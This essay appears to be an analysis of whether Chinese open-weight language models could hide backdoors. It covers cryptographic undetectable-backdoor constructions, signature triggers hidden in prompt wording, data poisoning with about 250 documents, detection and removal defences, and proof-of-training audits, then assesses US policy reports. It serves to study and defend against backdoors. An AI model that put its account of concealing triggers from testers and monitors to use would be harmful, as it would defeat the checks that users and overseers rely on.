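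*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which started this line of research, gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets it find a tiny change to any application, such as a few digits of the amount, that makes the model approve it. The firm then sells this service to applicants.

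### Two ideas from cryptography

A digital signature scheme, like the ones publishers use to sign model files, has two keys. The owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public verification key to check that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing signatures for many other messages.

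Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two very large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of the internet's security depends on them.

Computational indistinguishability makes "no test can tell" precise. Suppose a tester receives one model and runs any test that ends in an alarm or no alarm. The test's advantage is

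advantage = | P(alarm if the model has a backdoor) − P(alarm if it is clean) |

The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible test has a negligible advantage. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

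The advantage is the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If the two rates are practically equal, a clean result barely changes the probability of a backdoor, no matter how long the tester works.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the saboteur's models are computationally indistinguishable from those produced by a particular honest training procedure. A black-box tester can only send inputs and see outputs, while a white-box tester gets every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies, the training data.

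### Testers who can only send prompts

If one-way functions exist, a saboteur can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. The altered model contains an extra part that checks signatures:

altered model(x) = the saboteur's choice, if x contains a valid signature
altered model(x) = original model(x), otherwise

Any input on which the altered model and the original give different answers must contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible. Both models will therefore give the tester the same answers, and no analysis of those answers will tell the models apart. The argument doesn't depend on how the original model works inside, so it applies to a language model as much as to a loan classifier.

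A long random password would also keep testers from finding the backdoor by prompting, because there are too many possibilities to try. But anyone who found the password in the weights, or saw one triggering input, could add the password to other inputs. With signatures, the weights reveal only the verification key, which can't be used to make new triggers. A victim who found one triggering input in its logs could replay it as evidence but couldn't make another, because each signature fits only one message.

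A tester who has the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may well notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide that part, and they concede that someone who inspects the model may work out that it has a backdoor. An investigator who found the check could edit the weights so that it always passes, then watch what the model does. The theorem is therefore much more troubling for customers of a closed model than for people who download Qwen.

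### Testers who read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights, but only in much simpler networks. One type, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The saboteur trains the network normally on the right data and tampers only with the random weights, which look ordinary but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the model's answer.

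A test that detected this backdoor would have to distinguish the tampered numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a test could also be used to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption standards on them. A similar theorem for another type of neural network with one hidden layer assumes instead that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large set of randomly connected ones.

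This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key also gives its owner no special power, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Ordinary networks often have inputs on which a small change flips the answer, and someone without the key can efficiently find better changes than the key provides.

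Bogdanov and colleagues solved this problem in a deeper network. Its first layer is still random and fixed, and it compresses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained, but they must never shrink large differences or magnify small ones too much. The saboteur knows a secret change that, when added to any input, leaves the output almost the same. In a demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the network's internal representation of an altered picture was much closer to that of the original than another boot's was. Someone could use this to get a changed file past a filter that had approved the original.

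Every clean network of this kind contains pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but finding one is infeasible. The saboteur generates the first layer in a way that reveals a change to the input that barely affects the output. Clean and altered networks are so similar that even a tester with unlimited computing could barely tell them apart. If the network compresses n inputs to m numbers, any test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is 0.1, so a test with false alarms on 5% of clean networks would catch at most about 15% of altered ones.

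### Obfuscated models and hidden messages

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any network that its publisher obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how it works. The paper uses a kind of obfuscation which guarantees that no feasible test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and give the same output on every input.

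Their proof can be illustrated with a generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit number that looks random. Compare three programs:

1. The clean program has no backdoor.
2. The dead program contains a truly random 256-bit number. It would misbehave if its input contained a seed that generates this number. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so the chance that such a seed exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.
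3. The live program is the same, except that its number came from a seed that the saboteur kept.

The clean and dead programs almost certainly behave identically, so their obfuscated versions look alike. The dead and live programs differ only in a number that looks random in both. So no feasible test can distinguish the clean program from the live one.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest hiding the seed in the wording of a prompt, for example by using a common typo for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would take at least 128 words. The researchers assume that a reliable way to hide such messages exists.

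Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the required obfuscation far from practical. The proof also assumes that honest publishers obfuscate their models. DeepSeek and the others publish their models in a standard form with the architecture and code, so an obfuscated model would attract attention.

According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers in 2024. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the result as unelicitable, meaning that no feasible method can bring out the hidden behaviour without the key, even with access to the weights. But the construction isn't fully undetectable, so an inspector might notice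 something strange without being able to find out what it does.

### Which models the proofs cover

| Construction | Models it covers | What a tester can't do | Transformer trained in the ordinary way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Find a trigger, even with the weights | Yes, after the saboteur adds a signature check, which may be visible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer | Detect the backdoor, even with the weights | No |
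| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any that the publisher obfuscates | Detect the backdoor, even with the weights | Only if honest publishers obfuscate theirs too |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers with compiled parts | Bring out the behaviour, even with the weights | Not by training alone |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer | Detect the backdoor reliably, even with unlimited computing | No |

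None of these results establishes whether a publisher could hide a backdoor in an ordinary transformer from everyone who reads its weights. One obstacle is that proving a backdoor undetectable requires a clean network to compare against. The weights in the random networks come from a known distribution, so mathematicians can state exactly what a clean network looks like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the single-layer proof depends on this known distribution and on the lack of interactions between layers. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that honest training would have given Kimi K3.

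Researchers have begun to close the gap for image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports building the signature version alongside an image classifier. The backdoor worked, but it added considerable computing overhead and was hidden only from testers without the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* both cover modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence in *Backdoor Channels* as empirical, meaning the backdoor survived several particular defences.

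The weights that implement the backdoor might also look odd. In the Breakout experiment, AI models could translate a network into code when another model had designed its weights by hand, and a compiled signature check would also be designed rather than trained. But that network's designer wasn't trying to hide anything, and a small check would be easy to overlook among a trillion weights. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch signature checks that fit into a four-layer network and look more like trained weights, but they couldn't prove the checks undetectable.

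Fine-tuning probably wouldn't remove a signature backdoor. A company's training examples contain no valid signatures, so fine-tuning on them wouldn't directly train the model to respond differently to one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild a network at a similar size so that no amount of ordinary training changes it. A company would notice if its fine-tuning had no effect, so a saboteur would want to protect only the hidden part. The theorem doesn't cover rounding the weights, which changes nearly all of them at once. It is an open question whether backdoors that are hidden even from someone with the weights would survive further training.

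### When defence is possible

Defenders do better if they only have to judge one input at a time, as a company does when it monitors a model in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a second model that answers differently on the trigger but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
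4. The defender gets either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by collecting random inputs, labelling them with the suspect model's answers, and training a new model on them. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has only about an 18% chance of including any altered answer. The new model will therefore usually learn only the normal behaviour and give a different answer from the suspect model on the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a vote among the resulting models.

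With unlimited computing power, this works only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is, is the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For common kinds of network, it is at least roughly the number of weights. A very rare trigger could meet the condition even for a model with a trillion weights, but each fresh model would need more than a trillion examples. A company that could afford that could train its own flagship model instead of using Kimi.

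Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions exist, and so does the kind of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues use, then no feasible defence works for all programs of moderate size. A neural network can imitate any such program, so no feasible defence works for every neural network either. This result is about the worst possible network, though, and ordinary training may not produce one so hard to defend.

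Christiano and colleagues have a more hopeful result for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender only has to check how many questions it took to reach an answer for the suspicious input, because a rare trigger usually takes more questions than normal. This requires no retraining. They hope that similar defences, based on how a model reaches its answer, exist for other kinds of model, but they have few examples.

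Kaneko proved in October 2026 that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples can't have cryptographic strength. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the trigger. If the trigger is too complicated to learn this way, the attacker's training won't work either.

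Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Qwen2.5-7B, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models classified 86 to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models 85 to 93%. In the other test, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders' models did better than guessing on new lists.

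The theorem doesn't help with the first search of a downloaded model, because it requires examples of triggered inputs. A defender who has caught an attack may have some. Kaneko also got usable examples by searching backdoored models for triggers, and this worked for triggers that combined up to about eight separate phrases. But the search required knowing what output the backdoor would produce, and a tester of a real model usually doesn't know that.

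The result also distinguishes outsiders from publishers. An outsider who slips bad examples into a publisher's web data has limited control over training. A publisher can also write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and all the known cryptographic backdoors use methods like these.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Cryptographers have looked for ways to neutralize a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding different random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers, so that a tiny secret change to the input no longer matters. The defender has to know roughly how big the change could be, and a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can plan a bigger one.

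Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid asking the model about the suspicious input at all. They explain the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo 100, so that it keeps only the last two digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 5 + 3, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks the program for three sums:

5 + 40 = 45
3 − 40 = 63 (modulo 100)
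45 + 63 = 8 (modulo 100)

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1%. Corrupting only the sum 5 + 3 would achieve almost nothing, because the user very rarely asks for it.

This approach provably removes backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. For a linear rule, the user runs the model on random points on a line through the suspicious input and calculates the answer from its outputs. In the basic method, a model with 1,000 input numbers must have an error on most inputs about 20,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept in the final answer, though an improved version requires less accuracy. The proofs also assume that the distribution of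 inputs is known.

No simple rule gives the right reply to an email or the right fix for a program, so these proofs don't cover language models. A company could try something similar by having a different model paraphrase each email before the suspect model reads it. This should destroy an exact trigger phrase or an ordinary signature. A trigger that is an idea, such as a mention of Joe Biden, would survive. A saboteur could also add error correction so that a hidden message survives some changes. Paraphrasing also doesn't work for source code or contracts, where the exact words matter.

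### Would a publisher need this much protection?

A publisher who wanted a backdoor today could probably use one much simpler than a cryptographic backdoor, since CAISI has reported no search for hidden triggers and Jane Street's entrants found only one of the three triggers in full-size models. A backdoor from ordinary training can also pass for an accident, unlike a cryptographic one. People still argue about whether R1's worse code for Tibetan customers is deliberate, but if investigators found a signature check inside DeepSeek's weights, nobody would believe it got there by chance.

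Signatures keep a rival government from discovering the trigger and using the backdoor itself. They also protect the trigger from better search methods in future, which matters because the publisher can't take back released weights, though a future method might still reveal that the check exists. The main practical difficulty is delivering the signature to the model. A 512-bit signature takes about 86 letters, digits and symbols, which would look strange in an email, but coding agents routinely read similar strings in web addresses and checksums.

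## What would a publisher have to show about training?

Testers who have only the finished weights must look for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. Evidence about how the publisher trained the model could help. The publisher could describe the training, release enough material for others to repeat it, or provide records and proofs that outsiders can check.

### What publishers disclose

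*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, while IBM scored 95, so secrecy isn't specific to China. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, and none adequately disclosed how much it overlapped with the benchmarks they reported results on.

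DeepSeek publishes a lot about its methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the learning rates, the batch sizes and the fixes for sudden jumps in the training error. But it describes the pre-training data only broadly, as more than 32 trillion tokens of maths, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". An engineer could reproduce much of the training method from the report but couldn't check whether the training text paired Tibet with insecure code.

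Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 30 trillion tokens of training text in 119 languages and dialects, followed by about 5 trillion "higher-quality" tokens with more science, code and synthetic text. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), Alibaba released the newer Qwen3.8 without a technical report or a figure for the amount of training text.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, goes much further with its Olmo models. It publishes the training text as well as the code, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. Anyone can also download versions of the model saved after successive stages of post-training, which *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, far fewer than the Chinese flagships.

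If R1 had come with this much material, researchers could have used it to test CrowdStrike's explanation for its insecure code.

Publishing a list of the web sources used in training can help attackers poison those sources, as Vassilev and colleagues warned. A dishonest publisher could also release a clean dataset after training on a different one, so outsiders need some way to check that the weights were trained on the published data.

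### Training the model again

The most direct way is to repeat the training. Ai2 trained its 32-billion-weight model at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pre-training text at 5.93 trillion tokens, so a rerun would take about

5.93 × 10¹² ÷ 1,960 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 840,000 GPU-hours

That is $1.7 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed about three times as much arithmetic as V3, by the method Epoch AI used to check V3's cost, so repeating V4 Pro's pre-training would cost roughly $16 million at V3's cost per operation. A government could afford that occasionally. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every developer's training would have to spend as much on computing as all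 of them combined.

A rerun would also normally produce different weights, even with the same data and code. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips training a model often add up their results in whatever order they finish. Each later step then starts from slightly different weights, and the difference between the runs grows.

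The checksums of the two files therefore won't match, and a small deliberate change could go unnoticed among the accidental differences. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a partial solution, software that fixes the order of the additions so that a repeated calculation gives results identical to the last bit. DeepSeek built it mainly for debugging and doesn't report repeating a whole training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes another solution, in which the developer trains at higher precision and stores its rounding decisions for an auditor to copy. The method doesn't yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models.

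Partial reproductions cost less than full ones. In early 2025, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld for R1. Such a project can show that a published method works, but not that R1's weights came from that method alone, because the rebuilt data isn't DeepSeek's.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking samples of the training instead of repeating all of it. It works like this:

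1. The developer records the starting weights, the order of the training data, and copies of the model saved along the way.
2. An auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring copies.
3. The auditor loads the earlier copy of each pair and trains it on the recorded data.
4. If the result is close enough to the later copy, allowing for rounding, that stretch passes.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for ownership disputes and for customers who pay others to train models. They assumed a cheater who wants credit for training it hasn't done, and they argue that faking the training records takes at least as much computing as real training. But a publisher hiding a backdoor has trained the model, and may be willing to use more computing to conceal how.

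Random checks are also a poor way to find a single bad stretch. If the records cover 1,000 stretches and the publisher tampered with one, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 1% chance of picking it.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues tackled the harder problem of proving which data produced a model, even when the developer can spend a lot on cheating. Their method starts before training. The developer computes a hash H of each piece of data d, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

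s = H(H(d₁) H(d₂) … H(dₙ) r)

The number s then determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character anywhere in the data changes both. Without this rule, a dishonest publisher could invent a dataset afterwards and arrange it so that training seems to lead to the released weights.

The developer then gives the auditor the data, the code and the saved copies. The auditor recomputes s and looks for signs that the model really trained on this data in this order. The main sign is that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on:

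memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text

Suppose a model's average error on unseen text stays at 3.0, while its error on one passage is 3.0 before it trains on that passage, 2.6 just afterwards and 2.9 much later. Memorisation, the gap between the two errors, rises from 0 to 0.4 and then falls to 0.1. If it doesn't peak where the passage appears in the training records, something is wrong. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The auditor also looks for unusually large jumps between saved copies of the model and reruns those stretches of training, which takes additional computation.

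Choi and colleagues tried several ways of faking a training record. They joined the start of one training run to the end of another, which left a jump in the weights and a sudden gap in what the model had memorised. They then smoothed over the jump with invented intermediate copies of the model, but those had no memorisation peaks. The memorisation test also detected when they left some of the declared data out of training.

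Secretly added data is harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about. Rerunning a stretch of training exposed even a 5% addition of computer code, but a modest amount added in only a few places would go undetected. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, which may need very little data or only tiny changes to the weights. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the training data during training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for both R1 and V4.

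The experiments used GPT-2 and the open Pythia models, with at most a billion weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling up proof-of-learning and making it robust against cheating as unsolved problems. The auditor also has to see the developer's data and code, but outsiders can run the memorisation test themselves on fully open models, as Choi and colleagues did with Pythia.

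### Proofs from hardware and cryptography

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator can't alter, then sign a statement of its inputs and outputs. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used Intel and NVIDIA chips to sign hashes of the data, settings and finished weights. The checks added less than 6% to the running time when training GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on a collection of books, and at most about 2% when fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights.

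All of this ran on a single GPU, whereas DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reports that the GPUs' protected mode didn't yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA planned to add this. Users also have to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine, a big assumption when the publisher under suspicion owns it.

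Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. The proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights.

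Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of this training takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running the step. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one GPU. If full pre-training had the same overhead, a proof for a model like V4 Pro would cost about $16 billion.

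Liang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the developer prove something easier. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. This could help customers of closed models, but people who have downloaded Qwen can already run the test themselves.

### When the publisher doesn't know either

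Even a perfect proof of training data would show only which text the publisher used. If someone else had planted examples in that text, an honest publisher could prove every step and still release a model with a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed how few examples it might take to poison a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

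At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made little difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For V4 Pro, 0.1% would be 33 billion tokens, while 250 documents come to about 420,000. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough at V4 Pro's scale, which is more than 100 times the largest training run in the experiment.

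Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pre-training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment with a Pythia model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Sabotaging a coding agent might take more poisoned examples or be harder to hide.

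The team also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. If a publisher buys training examples, as DeepSeek says it does, one bad contractor could supply enough poisoned ones to have the same effect.

A dishonest publisher could exploit this too by planting the documents on the web, collecting them along with everything else, and then truthfully proving what it trained on. If anyone found the backdoor, the publisher could blame a stranger. The auditor's best hope would be to find the planted documents first, among perhaps billions of others.

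The table compares the evidence against three worries. A supplier here means a company that provides data or computing to the publisher.

| Evidence | Dishonest publisher | Compromised supplier | Poisoned public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published data and code | Weak, since the publisher may have used other data | Lets outsiders search the supplied data | Lets outsiders search, if they know what to look for |
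| Exact rerun | Strong, but costly and not yet shown for a large model | Catches altered weights but not bad data | None, because the rerun learns the same poison |
| Proof-of-learning or proof of training data | Catches large lies but misses small additions | Catches large changes to the training | None |
| Signed statement from a chip | Strong if nobody has tampered with the hardware, but shown only on one GPU | Catches data swapped after approval | None |
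| Cryptographic proof | Strong, but practical only for small add-ons | Catches data swapped after approval | None |

Publishers could collect some of this evidence with little extra work. Choi and colleagues' method requires a publisher to fix the data order and starting weights in advance, keep the random seeds and save copies of the model, which developers routinely do. An auditor trusted by both sides could then inspect the data in private, so rivals wouldn't see it. But a publisher that had distilled American models without permission would have a strong reason to refuse an audit, even if it had never planted a backdoor.

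## What have governments and companies concluded, and does it follow?

Publishers offer outsiders little proof of how they trained their models, so governments and companies have to use other grounds to decide whether to trust the models. These include evaluation results, Chinese law, past experience with foreign technology, and how much the decision-maker would lose by being wrong.

### Lutnick's statement

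When NIST released the first CAISI evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In the same press release, NIST warned more mildly that the models' security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

The hijacking results support calling DeepSeek's 2025 models "dangerous" for a company that gives an agent running on one of them access to its email or files. The jailbreak results support a warning to anyone offering those models to the public. But the low benchmark scores aren't a danger in themselves, and the tests covered only three models from one company, so a conclusion about "foreign AI" is far too broad.

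"Shortsighted" is a prediction, and some later results went against it. By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks, and in July the public hijacking attacks all failed against GLM-5.2. Lutnick's conclusion could still hold, but only if depending on a foreign supplier is unwise even when its product is good, which no benchmark tests.

### The House report

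On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Its fifth finding is that the danger grows as Chinese models improve, and that their behavior "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Lutnick had cited the models' weakness as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, whereas the committees cited their strength. If both count as reasons, most of the argument probably rests on something other than the test results. In the foreword, the two chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

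Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists the main evidence for the fifth finding:

- Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects.
- NIST and an American AI developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own.
- For about $4,400, somebody cut that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%.

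Only the first of these is about behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss. The prompts in a standard coding benchmark would never mention Tibet, so it couldn't reveal the effect CrowdStrike reported. But nobody outside the company has reproduced the effect, and CrowdStrike itself suspects it is a side effect of other training. Others have claimed more than the study supports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, titled its 2025 account *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*.

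The other two items are about misuse. Evaluators did detect the ability to build exploits. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. The chairmen also cite break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Stopping American companies from using DeepSeek wouldn't have protected those banks, because the attacker could still have downloaded the model.

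Still, the committees are right that ordinary evaluations may not detect hidden behaviour. The planted-behaviour experiments and the cryptographic proofs support them, though both apply to models from any country. What to do about it depends on the stakes. Suppose an American model would cost a government agency $1 million more, and a backdoor in the Chinese one would cost it $500 million on average. The American model is the better choice if the probability of a backdoor is above

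1 million / 500 million = 0.2%

If the probability of sabotage starts at 5%, a clean scan with a 95% detection rate lowers it only to 0.3%, so the agency could reasonably refuse the model whatever the testers found. A company that would save the same amount but lose only $5 million from sabotage could accept the model at any probability below 20%. The committees' proposal to bar Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure can be defended this way without any evidence of sabotage. That defense still requires an estimate of how likely sabotage is, which the published tests barely change.

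*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include systematically evaluating Chinese models. Judging by the committees' fifth finding, more ordinary tests wouldn't be enough. The recommendation would add the most if it funded searches for hidden triggers, which CAISI has yet to report for any Chinese model.

The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. That follows from the case of Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built it on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Customers who don't know which model they are using can't look up its evaluations. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, but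 according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim is to discourage use without imposing new restrictions.

### What the companies tested

The companies the committees investigated, by contrast, had concluded that the models were good enough to use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each.

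The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, but news accounts of their report describe what the companies use and hardly mention how they tested it. Executives' public reasons are mostly price and performance. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", and The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya moved his company's work to Kimi K2 because it performed better. A company can check both on its own tasks, so these conclusions follow from evidence it can easily get. Those checks don't show whether a guest could hijack Airbnb's assistant with a cleverly worded message.

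Airbnb could learn a lot about that from its own traffic. Its assistant handles 240,000 conversations in three days, and if none of them failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one a day with 95% confidence. This works only if the company can recognise a failure. Checking the summaries is harder. At one minute to compare each summary with the original call, checking all 250,000 would take about 520 people working eight-hour days, so Airbnb would have to rely on samples.

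DoorDash also told the committees that it estimated replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. This suggests Chinese models are usually much easier to remove than Huawei's equipment was, at least when a company knows where it uses them.

### A verdict in 72 hours

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Remler complains that the first three assessments came out weeks or months after the models, and after CAISI's analysts had finished. Some of the delay was therefore in publishing, and a deadline could fix that part.

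The assessment of Kimi K3 came closest to that speed, appearing a week after launch, but it covered only hacking. Moonshot uploaded the weights 11 days after launch, so a 72-hour limit would also have to specify whether it starts at launch or when the weights are released. The table estimates what would fit within that limit, based on how much effort earlier tests took.

| Test | Effort | Feasible in 72 hours? |
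|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks and known attacks | Mostly computing time | Yes |
| Comparing code written for different customers | 30,250 prompts in CrowdStrike's study, plus some checking by hand | Yes, if the prompts are ready |
| Scanning for backdoors with a fixed output | Perhaps 29 hours for V4 Pro with BAIT | Only if engineers have adapted the scanner beforehand |
| Looking for hidden behaviour by hand | 160 person-hours in the sandbagging game | Yes, with seven people, though the original team caught only one of two |
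| Writing new hijacking attacks for the model | Open-ended | Only a first attempt |
| Testing fine-tuned copies | Depends on copies that don't exist yet | No |

A 72-hour assessment could therefore cover capability and resistance to known attacks fairly well, which would help the many companies that start trying a new model within days. But readers might treat an early clean result as clearance, even though problems can come to light much later. CrowdStrike published its findings about R1's code ten months after DeepSeek released the model. Remler also proposes a classified testing programme at the Energy Department, which would be better for finding hidden triggers because it needn't finish in three days.

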